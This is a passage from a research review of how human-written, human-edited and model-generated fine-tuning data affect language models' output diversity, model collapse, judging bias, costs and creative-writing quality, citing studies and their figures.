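In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt kept about 13,500 Dolly prompts for training and varied the answers. One training set used the original answers, written by Databricks employees. In the single-source synthetic sets, one Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt. In the multi-source sets, four models, including one Llama, each answered a quarter of the prompts. They built synthetic sets with small, medium and large generators, then trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

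The employees' answers averaged 78.5 tokens and the models' averaged 243.2. The human answers scored 89.15 for lexical diversity on a scale based on Self-BLEU, and the synthetic answers scored 79.60, although the scores listed for the twelve generators average about 81.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.5, close to the employees' score, while Llama 8B scored only 75.8. Length probably explains part of the gap, because a longer answer has more chances to repeat a phrase.

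Schaffelder and Gatt also fitted a curve to the growth of each author's vocabulary. By their formula, a million tokens of human answers contain about 64,000 different words, and a million tokens from Llama 8B contain about 43,000. But the human answers are shorter, so a million tokens of them cover about three times as many questions, and therefore more topics.

The gap in semantic diversity was small, with scores of 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models. The test was unlikely to show a large gap because it compared random sentences, mostly from answers to different questions, which have little in common whoever writes them.

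The students then answered about 1,500 held-out questions. In the table, output perplexity is the untuned model's perplexity on each student's answers, and the lexical scores use the same scale as before.

| Student | Training answers | Output perplexity | Perplexity on human text | Lexical diversity within answers | Lexical diversity across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (untuned) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
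| 8B | Llama 8B | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| 8B | Four small models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| 8B | Human | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 |
| 70B | None (untuned) | 1.20 | 5.94 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| 70B | Llama 405B | 1.17 | 5.71 | 77.5 | 57.2 |
| 70B | Four large models | 1.42 | 4.86 | 78.8 | 61.7 |
| 70B | Human | 2.41 | 3.68 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

Training the 8B model on its own answers made its output slightly more predictable and made human text harder for it to predict. Training on answers from four generators had the opposite effect on both measures, and training on human answers had a much larger effect in the same direction. The model trained on human answers did better on human text partly because the same employees wrote the training and test answers.

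The lexical results are less clear. Human data gave the most varied wording within answers, but the 8B student trained on it had the lowest score of the four across answers. The across-answer scores use only 100 answers from each student, so small differences mean little. For the 70B student, data from four large generators did about as well as human data.

The single-source and multi-source sets differed in more than the number of generators. The single source was always a Llama model, so its text was unusually familiar to the students, and the 8B student was trained on its own text. Three quarters of each multi-source set came from other model families. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source diversity from the wider effect of mixing different styles. Training a student only on Gemma's answers would have helped to show whether one unfamiliar generator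 gives the same benefit as four.

Both students had already had fine-tuning and preference training before the experiment, so the results show how further training changes an existing assistant. A base model might respond differently. LoRA may also have reduced the effects, because it limits how much training can change a model.

### Side effects on refusals and judging

Dolly contains ordinary questions, yet training on it weakened the students' refusals of harmful requests. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), the 8B student's average for plain requests rose from 1.18 to 3.11 after training on human answers, but only to 1.27 with synthetic answers from one generator and 1.21 with answers from four. For disguised requests, all three kinds of data raised the average by similar amounts, from 2.46 to between 3.24 and 3.54.

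Human data also lowered the quality of the 8B student's replies to the plain requests, from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5, so some of the harmful replies were too poor to be of much use. Synthetic data left quality almost unchanged. Schaffelder and Gatt point out that fluent harmful answers are often more dangerous. Using more generators did not always reduce the damage. When the 70B student faced disguised requests, four small generators did less damage than one, but four large ones did more.

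Llama 3.1 70B gave all these scores, with no human ratings to check them against. It rates Llama's writing much higher than people's, so its scores may overstate the drop in quality.

Earlier sections treated that preference as a source of error, but the last experiment measured it as an outcome of training. For 100 news articles, the students compared pairs of summaries written by people and several models. Self-preference is the average score a judge gives its own model's summaries minus the average it gives the other authors' summaries.

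| Training answers | 8B self-preference | 70B self-preference | 8B preference for model text | 70B preference for model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One generator | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Four generators | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

Training on human answers removed the 8B judge's self-preference and greatly reduced the 70B judge's. But the 8B judge now gave every author a score between 0.49 and 0.51, as a judge choosing at random would. When it rated the summaries one at a time, it still scored the human ones 0.44 points lower than the models' on a five-point scale, compared with 0.57 before training. It had probably lost much of its ability to choose between two summaries, and may not have become fairer. The 70B judge still distinguished between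 authors, so its smaller improvement is better evidence that human data reduces the bias.

### Mixing human and generated data

Most developers combine human and synthetic answers, so the effect of the proportions matters in practice. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about long texts and to complete short stories. For each task, they generated seven datasets of increasing diversity by changing the number of topics given to the generator or the share of paraphrased questions.

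More diverse generated data lowered the students' loss on human test examples, but human training data always gave a lower loss, even for stories, where some of the generated sets had more varied wording than the human one. In a second experiment, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* kept the size of the training set fixed and raised the generated share. Performance gradually declined in both tasks and for all three students. The diversity of the story data first rose and then fell, because the first generated stories added new wording and later ones repeated it.

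Loss on human text favours human training data because a trained model could give good answers in a different style and still score badly. Zhu and colleagues found that moderately diverse generated examples could improve performance when they were added to a small human dataset instead of replacing part of it.

Choosing a data mixture by benchmark scores can give a different result than choosing it by output diversity. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the average score rose from 13.8 with ordinary web text to a peak of 16.8 when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic. That study concerned pretraining and did not measure diversity, so it does not contradict the fine-tuning results.

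### Repeated training on generated text

A small loss of diversity could grow if each model is trained on the previous one's output, which can end in model collapse. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on human text, used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on that dataset. They repeated this until they had six models. The table shows distinct-3, the number of distinct three-word sequences as a percentage of all three-word sequences.

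| Author of the text | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.1 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| First model, trained on human text | 68.5 | 48.3 | 44.2 |
| Sixth model | 49.2 | 29.5 | 38.6 |

The first model was trained only on human-written text, but its wording was much less varied than people's. For stories, this first step accounts for most of the total loss of variety. Training on human-written data therefore doesn't guarantee varied output, since the model and the way researchers sample from it also reduce variety.

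Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in creative tasks. This holds for sentence structure, where the score for stories fell from 4.23 to 1.96 between the first and sixth models, but not for distinct-3, which fell by about 19 points for summaries and abstracts and by less than 6 for stories. The sampling settings may be responsible, since the researchers used a higher temperature for stories than for summaries, and a low temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often.

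Guo and colleagues added new human-written stories in every round, about a fifth of each training set, but this only slightly slowed the decline in diversity. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that a grammar filter scored lowest made the decline faster, probably because such filters score conventional sentences higher.

Some experiments have reported much faster collapse, with phrases repeating after a few rounds. A sampling fault can produce this. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight small base models on their own continuations of Wikipedia text, generated with vLLM. This widely used program picks each token by dividing every candidate's probability by a random number and taking the largest result. If a whole batch shares one random seed, every request gets the same random numbers. A token with a probability of 5% that is assigned the number 0.01 then has about an 83%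 chance of being chosen, and it has the same advantage in every request. Training on the batch makes that token more probable, so if the next round reuses the seed, the token is assigned 0.01 again and is chosen even more often.

When a fault caused requests to share and reuse a seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed above 99%. Seven of the eight models showed a similar contrast. Without the fault, five models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent. Almost all the word sequences from those three remained distinct, so their output would still score as highly diverse on a lexical measure.

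Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the published data of one earlier study, but did not check how many others had it. The fault probably does not explain Guo and colleagues' slower decline, because Guo and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 or lower, and at 0.7 the fault did no such damage in the two models Liu and Han tested.

### Sameness across assistants

If many developers train on text from the same few generators, their assistants may also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers say the causes are unclear but may include shared data or contamination from synthetic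 text.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

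Open Assistant offers a cleaner comparison, because its guidelines forbade volunteers to use GPT models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) used 390 Open Assistant prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models.

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
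| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

In the fairest comparison, between different models and different people, the models were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and different people's. Davey and colleagues did not repeat that check for pairs of different models.

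This is good evidence that current assistants vary less than a group of volunteers. It doesn't show that synthetic demonstrations are the cause, because assistants usually also go through preference training and often reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning or preference training

The Allen Institute released versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure which stages reduce the diversity of the model's output. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

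| Model | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity during SFT on reasoning traces from two generators. Instruct started from that narrowed model and regained some diversity when trained on answers from a wider range of sources, but preference training then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more generators, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, since only Think's has reasoning traces and only Instruct's has human-written answers.

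The two models ended with almost the same diversity, which suggests that the choice of demonstrations affects when diversity falls more than how far it has fallen by the end of training. The benefits of human or multi-source data that Schaffelder and Gatt measured might therefore shrink if preference training followed. Neither study tested this with human answers.

Karouzos and colleagues found that semantic diversity fell in Olmo 3 even where the wording became more varied, whereas Guo and colleagues found that lexical diversity fell while semantic diversity stayed stable. These results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues compared repeated answers to one prompt, while Guo and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, which keep the answers varied in meaning.

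Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on the HumanEval programming test, compared with about 60% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

The narrowing among correct answers is a practical drawback because taking the most common of several answers helps only if the attempts differ. One RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off each answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly on a single attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and by 7 points for Think.

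## Human edits and fixed budgets: what paid human work buys

People wrote most of the human answers in these comparisons from scratch, which is expensive. A developer can instead pay someone to correct a model's draft, describe what is wrong with it, or pick the better of two drafts. These jobs usually take less time per example, and the model writes more of the final text.

### Experts revise Alpaca

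In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested human-edited answers on Alpaca. They took a random sample of 6,000 of its demonstrations and recruited 17 language experts, including translators, editors and technical writers, with an average of 11 years' experience. The experts set aside 1,088 examples, mostly because the prompt lacked something it needed or required specialist knowledge. They revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,900, with instructions to fix every fault, not only the serious ones.

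Correcting facts or arithmetic was the main change in only 6.7% of the revised answers. In 43.7%, the experts mainly added explanation, background or further points, and in 23.3% they mainly changed the layout or tone. They rewrote most of the rest to make the text more fluent or relevant.

The researchers put the revised examples back into the full dataset and trained LLaMA 7B on it. They also trained a model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts, and had it revise nearly all 52,000 examples. The table shows win rates against reference answers on four sets of prompts, whose names include the number of prompts. PandaLM, a small open model, judged the answers, and a tie counts as half a win.

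| Training data | CoachLM150 | PandaLM170 | Vicuna80 | Self-Instruct252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0 | 62.6 | 38.8 | 53.8 |
| Alpaca with 2,301 expert revisions | 52.0 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Alpaca revised by CoachLM | 67.7 | 83.5 | 46.9 | 76.0 |

The expert revisions changed only 4% of the dataset and raised the win rate by an average of 2.9 points. That is about 17 extra wins in 652 comparisons, and the PandaLM prompts are a sample of the Self-Instruct ones, so the result is not very certain. But the win rate on CoachLM150 rose steadily as the researchers added more revisions, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

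The work took 129 person-days, or about 18 revised examples a day including filtering and quality control. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model trained on 7,300 expert revisions would match the one trained on data revised by CoachLM, but this is a linear extrapolation to three times the amount of data they had. At the same pace, 7,300 revisions would take about 410 person-days.

CoachLM's revisions had a much larger effect, but only part of it came from the experts' work. The revisions lengthened the average answer from 44 words to 143, which may have appealed to the judge. Three human reviewers who did not know which model wrote each answer also preferred the resulting model, scoring it 64.3 out of 100 against 58.6 for the original Alpaca, but their marking criteria also rewarded detail. Much of the improvement came from the existing abilities of ChatGLM2, the chat model CoachLM was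 built on, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained ChatGLM2 and plain LLaMA on all 2,301 expert revisions and used each as the reviser, the assistant trained on ChatGLM2's output scored 56.7% on CoachLM150 and the one trained on LLaMA's scored 49.3%, compared with 48.0% for the original Alpaca.

Huawei, where the researchers work, later added CoachLM to a data-cleaning system as a step before human editing. The editors' output rose from about 80 acceptable examples a day to nearly 100. After allowing for the editors' growing experience, the researchers attribute a gain of 15% to 20% to CoachLM. One evaluator reported a case in which CoachLM kept an invented fact and expanded on it.

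### Edits at Nvidia and Meta

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of edits that Nvidia bought through two contractors. Open models wrote the drafts, three to five annotators commented on each one, and a separate group edited 14,461 drafts to follow the comments. More than 7,000 people took part, and the rules forbade them to use language models. The researchers left out drafts that most annotators considered perfect or useless.

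Outside coding, edited answers were on average within 100 characters of the drafts' length. Coding answers grew from 2,244 characters to 3,026, probably because editors added code comments and handled unusual cases. Some early editors ignored the comments they were given and made their own changes, which shortened the answers by 122 characters on average. The researchers point out that deleting text is easier than writing it, so a buyer who pays for edits also has to check them.

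Nvidia used the edits to train an editing model. In the finished system, one model drafts an answer, a second comments on it and the editing model revises it before the user sees anything. After SFT alone, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged. The researchers suspect that the loss encouraged copying, because the human editors had kept most of each draft, so copying it predicted most of the tokens correctly. Reinforcement learning removed the problem. An assistant trained on lightly edited answers would likewise get most of its training signal from text that a model wrote.

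On Arena-Hard's difficult requests, comments and edits raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 70B from 85.0 to 87.0. When the researchers prompted Nemotron to criticise and edit its own answers, it scored 84.6. The human data therefore added about 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. On the easier prompts in AlpacaEval 2, Nemotron did slightly better without the human data (64.6 against 62.8).

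The researchers also trained ordinary assistants on the system's final answers to about 22,000 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B rose to 88.8 on Arena-Hard, but a model had revised those answers, and Nemotron, which drafted them, already scored 85.0. Training a second model on Nemotron's unedited drafts would have shown how much the editing added.

Meta's annotators edited answers while collecting preference data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they compared two model answers at each turn of a conversation, then improved the better one, either directly or by telling the model what to change. For some prompts this produced three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top. Meta used the rankings to help train a reward model. For SFT, Llama 3 typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected one. The edits therefore influenced which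 model-written answers became demonstrations, but Meta's account of this process does not separate their effect from that of the rankings.

Developers get some edits for free. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the corrections people make to a writing or coding assistant's answers. Developers can train on the corrected text as a demonstration or treat it as the preferred answer in a pair. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) collected and classified professional writers' edits to literary prose.

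### Comments in place of edits

Few studies compare model-generated, edited and human-written answers to the same prompts. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) comes close, though people described the faults and a model made the changes. An early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarised 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, a paid annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The model then wrote five revisions and picked the one it judged to follow the comment best.

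The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revised summaries and, separately, on the annotators' own. The revised summaries worked as well or better at every dataset size they tried, up to 5,000. The comparison was fair to the annotators' summaries because the researchers chose the training settings that worked best on them. The annotators also wrote good summaries, which evaluators preferred to those of the original Reddit users 72% of the time.

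An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), also included the unrevised drafts. With 100 training examples, the student's summaries beat human ones 44% of the time after training on the model's first drafts and 51% after training on the revisions. The standard error was five points for each figure, so the difference is only suggestive.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) applied the method to Python. Its explanation for the benefit resembles the familiarity hypothesis. A corrected program stays close to what the model would have written and fixes the kind of bug the model tends to make, so training on it requires smaller changes to the model than training on the benchmark's own solutions. Comments from a model were less effective than comments from people. InstructGPT found nothing to correct in 14% of the programs,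 while human annotators always found something. The researchers expected this gap to narrow as models improved, and today's models are much better at finding bugs than InstructGPT was.

*Beemo* (2024) already contains the texts for a full three-way experiment. For each of 2,187 prompts from No Robots, it provides a human answer, a model answer and an expert's edit of the model answer, along with edits by Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. It is a benchmark, not a training study, but a researcher could train the same base model separately on each version. It has about twice as many prompts as LIMA.

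### The same money on each side

Most comparisons use equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, although human examples cost far more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead gave both the same budget. Two members of the team had worked with Junmo Kang in 2023 on whether a fixed sum is better spent on human labels or on distilling a larger model.

The new study trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each training example was a pair of answers with one marked as better. The researchers used the better answers as demonstrations for SFT and then used the pairs for DPO. For the synthetic data, an 8B version of Tülu 3 played both the user and the assistant and wrote two versions of the last answer. Qwen3 32B compared each pair 32 times, and the answer it chose in the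 majority of comparisons was marked as better.

They priced a human example at $1.30, a synthetic conversation at 1.02 cents and a synthetic summary at 1.94 cents.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on both tasks. Most of its benefit in conversation came from the first few hundred dollars. Further spending added little for Llama and Qwen. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3's preference data stayed close to the base model's score up to $1,000. At $13,000, they passed the best synthetic result for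 Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

Human data never matched synthetic data in summarisation. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 human examples to return to 41%.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, is from a different developer than the models that produced the synthetic data. Its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of 50 conversations, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 80%. The student models trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers than those trained on human data, so a bias toward longer answers does not explain their lead.

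The human data may have looked worse at low budgets because the models had too little training. Banerjee and colleagues trained every model with the same settings, including two passes through its data in batches of 16, so a model trained on 307 human examples was updated about 40 times, while one trained on 39,200 synthetic examples was updated about 4,900 times. More passes, such as the 16 used for InstructGPT, might have improved the results from the small human datasets.

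### Splitting the budget

Because the prices differ so much, even a budget spent mostly on human data buys more synthetic examples. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to human data, the ratio of human to synthetic examples is

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one example. For conversations, the cost ratio is about 1 to 130. Spending 95% of $13,000 on people buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Spending 99% buys 9,900 and about 13,000.

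Banerjee and colleagues tried splits between these two. On average over two runs, almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two pure datasets, and some did worse than both. With mixed data, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, below the 59% with human data alone.

That result is odd, because the 99% split contains only 100 fewer human examples than the pure human set. The extra synthetic summaries must have done some harm, possibly because their style differs. In the examples that the two studies print, the synthetic summaries describe the poster in the third person, while the Reddit summaries are written in the first person, so a mixture would teach the student two incompatible styles. Rewriting one set to match the other would test this.

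### What the prices cover

The $1.30 figure comes from an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful output from a model. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but careful writing or editing can cost far more. At an invented rate of $300 a day for an expert, each Alpaca revision in *CoachLM* would have cost about $17, and $13,000 would buy about 770. At the pace of Huawei's editors, an example would cost between $3 and $4.

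Of the $1,068 spent on the full set of synthetic conversations, $1,053 paid for Qwen to choose between answers, with 32 votes on each pair, and less than $16 paid for writing the text. A developer who wanted only demonstrations could skip the votes and pay about a hundredth of a cent per conversation. The price gap for demonstrations alone is therefore probably much wider than 130 to 1, although unfiltered answers might be worse.

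### Who wrote the "human" answers

Most of the human data in this study is people's judgments of model-written text. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 17 language models for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and paid people to choose the better of two. The general-purpose part, which Banerjee and colleagues used, has 18,638 pairs. Anthropic's HH dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also records crowd workers' choices between answers from Anthropic's models.

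People wrote only some of the summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists 64,709 comparisons used to train OpenAI's last reward model, and 28,242 of them include a human-written summary, so people wrote at most 44% of the preferred summaries. Banerjee and colleagues used a larger release of this data, in which the share may differ.

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Who chose the better one |
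|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 17 language models | three to five paid annotators |
| Anthropic HH | Anthropic's models | a crowd worker |
| OpenAI summaries | models and Reddit users | paid labellers |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters |
| Synthetic data | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3 32B |

For conversation, then, the $13,000 result mainly compares human and model judgments of model-written answers, so it is little evidence about human-written demonstrations. HelpSteer3's answers also came from stronger models than the synthetic set's. Its 17 models included Nemotron 4 340B and Mistral Large 2, while a single 8B model wrote all the synthetic conversations. HelpSteer3's eventual lead on two of the three base models could have come from these stronger models, from its real users' prompts or from the annotators' choices. Having Qwen3 32B choose between the same HelpSteer3 answers would isolate the value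 of the human choices and would cost about a cent per pair.

The synthetic set had its own advantage, because its conversations imitated the format and length of Anthropic's HH data, which also supplied the test prompts. HelpSteer3's examples were almost six times as long. According to the main text, HH did worse than HelpSteer3 as training data, so a matching format was evidently not enough. According to the appendix, however, the researchers used HH only for testing and as a template.

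SHP is the only source in which people wrote all the answers, and it gave the worst results. Every base model scored lower after training on it than before. But SHP consists of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and people vote for comments that are funny or visible as well as helpful. Forum comments also aren't written the way an assistant would answer. Filtering by subject and score didn't help. These results are a reason for caution about using forum posts as demonstrations, but they don't show how a paid writer's answers would compare.

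A fair test would spend the same amount on paying one group of people to write answers and another to rank model answers. OpenAI's researchers considered a similar test in 2020. They wrote that a fair comparison with supervised training would have needed labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing demonstrations, which they judged "prohibitively expensive".

### A small human share

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) suggests that human data is much more valuable. The study used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new claims, or questions with their answers, from the source texts and some real examples. Ashok and May then trained Llama 3 8B on sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

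Replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. A closer test of this range used sets of 5,000 examples (500 for the smallest dataset). Models trained on 97.5% synthetic data, which leaves 125 human examples in a set of 5,000, did better than those trained on synthetic data alone for all eight datasets and all three random seeds.

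This does not contradict Banerjee and colleagues' results on mixing, because they never tried such a small human share. In their conversation mixtures, people supplied about 13% to 44% of the examples. They suggest adding a small amount of targeted human data as future work.

The tasks also differ in what counts as a good answer. Ashok and May tested their models on held-out examples from the same human datasets, with measures such as exact match, so a model scored higher if it learned the annotators' habits. GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer than the human ones and reused more of the source text's wording. The human annotators mostly asked about the beginning of a text, while GPT-3.5 drew on more of it. From a hundred or so real examples, a student model can learn how long an answer should be and which claims an annotator counts as supported. A judge comparing two helpful replies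 has no such fixed convention, so a model has less to learn from a few human examples. Ashok and May acknowledge that they did not test whether the benefit carries over to human examples from other sources.

They also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They fitted a curve to the results for synthetic sets of different sizes, then added 200 human examples and used the curve to estimate how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to do as well. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the 200 human examples helped as much as more than 17,000 synthetic ones. WANLI's "human" examples are partly synthetic, since GPT-3 drafted them and crowd workers revised and labelled them.

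At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for conversations, those 200 examples would cost $260 and the 17,000 synthetic ones about $170, so the synthetic data would still be cheaper. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the curve puts the equivalent number of synthetic examples at 200,000, which would cost about $2,000. Ashok and May warn against taking such figures literally and suggest that synthetic data alone may never reach the same level on some tasks. A developer can check this for about $160, the cost of 125 human examples at the same price.

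## Creative writing

A story prompt, like a request for advice, has no single right answer. Model-generated stories also pose a problem of style as training data, because a phrase that works once becomes a fault when it recurs too often. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* reports that the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote. Phrases such as "mix of" and "weight of" were common in the models' paragraphs but rare or absent in published human ones on the same subjects. Someone checking demonstrations one at a time would probably accept each of these phrases, but a student model trained on thousands of such stories would learn to overuse them.

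Language models can be poor judges of creative writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled 4,729 judgments of writing quality, more than half of them from experts. On one set of 1,120 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the experts' preference only 7.5% of the time, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 agreed 67.7% of the time. A program built to detect AI writing picked the preferred text in every pair, which means that the experts always preferred the human text.

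Further training may not help small judges. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7B models through fine-tuning and preference training. The models wrote more predictable stories at each stage. As judges, they barely moved towards favouring predictable stories, but a story's length and its position in the pair swayed them more. The most informative studies of prose therefore use human readers.

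### What professional writers change

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* took paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker* and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing prompt. One of three models answered each prompt, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eight writers with creative writing degrees first edited 200 of the answers and described each fault in their own words. The paper merged the resulting 50 or so labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers then edited all 1,057 answers, assigning a category to each of their 8,035 changes.

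| Category | Typical fault | Share of edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28 |
| Poor sentence structure | run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20 |
| Unnecessary exposition | stating what the reader can already infer | 18 |
| Cliché | overused images and comparisons | 17 |
| Purple prose, lack of detail, inconsistent tense | ornate description, vague generalities, shifts between past and present | 17 together |

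The shares and the writers' quality scores were similar for all three models. Most edits replaced one phrase with another, but deletions outnumbered insertions by more than two to one. By contrast, the experts who revised Alpaca's answers for *CoachLM* mostly added explanation, so the kind of explanation that improves an assistant's advice can make its fiction worse.

Some edits replaced vague phrases in the model's text with specific facts. One writer cut a line about "the unsaid words that floated between them" and wrote instead that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was Black.

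The writers agreed only partly on what was wrong. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others about six. The passages they marked overlapped by 57% on the study's measure, or 23% when the category of problem also had to match.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing how each version was produced. They ranked the professionally edited version first 65% of the time, and its average rank was 1.5. The model's own edits, made using the writers' changes as examples, averaged 2.0, and the unedited drafts averaged 2.5. The model's edits ranked no higher when a writer had already marked the weak passages, so its main weakness was in rewriting rather than finding faults.

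No judge ranked a paragraph that they had edited, but they had all used the same seven categories, which may have made their tastes more alike. The ranking is good evidence that professional editing improves model prose. It left out the published paragraphs that the prompts were based on, so it doesn't show how edited prose compares with prose that a person wrote from scratch.

### Training on the edits

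Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, who also ran the editing study, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 paragraphs from a slightly larger version of that study's dataset. Each model learned to mark the weak phrases in a draft, rewrite them and produce the corrected paragraph. The researchers also trained a small reward model on the edits.

For each of 100 new drafts, the fine-tuned model wrote 20 edited versions, and the researchers dropped any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each prompt.

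| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| A random edited version that scored at least as high as the draft | 2.09 |
| The edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |

Choosing the best of many edits helped about three times as much as editing alone. The human edits were therefore more useful for teaching a model to recognise good prose than for teaching it to write, at least with this amount of data. However, the fine-tuned models learned only to repair drafts. The study did not test the edited paragraphs as ordinary demonstrations, which would have required training a model to produce them directly from the prompts.

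Chakrabarty and colleagues also used a retrained version of the reward model to compare people with newer models. When both worked from the same detailed description, student writers had a median score of 8.6 out of 10, and the best models about 7. This is weak evidence because the retraining added 180 human paragraphs, all scored 7.5 or 10. The reward model may have learned to recognise human writing and score it highly.

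### Emulating fifty authors

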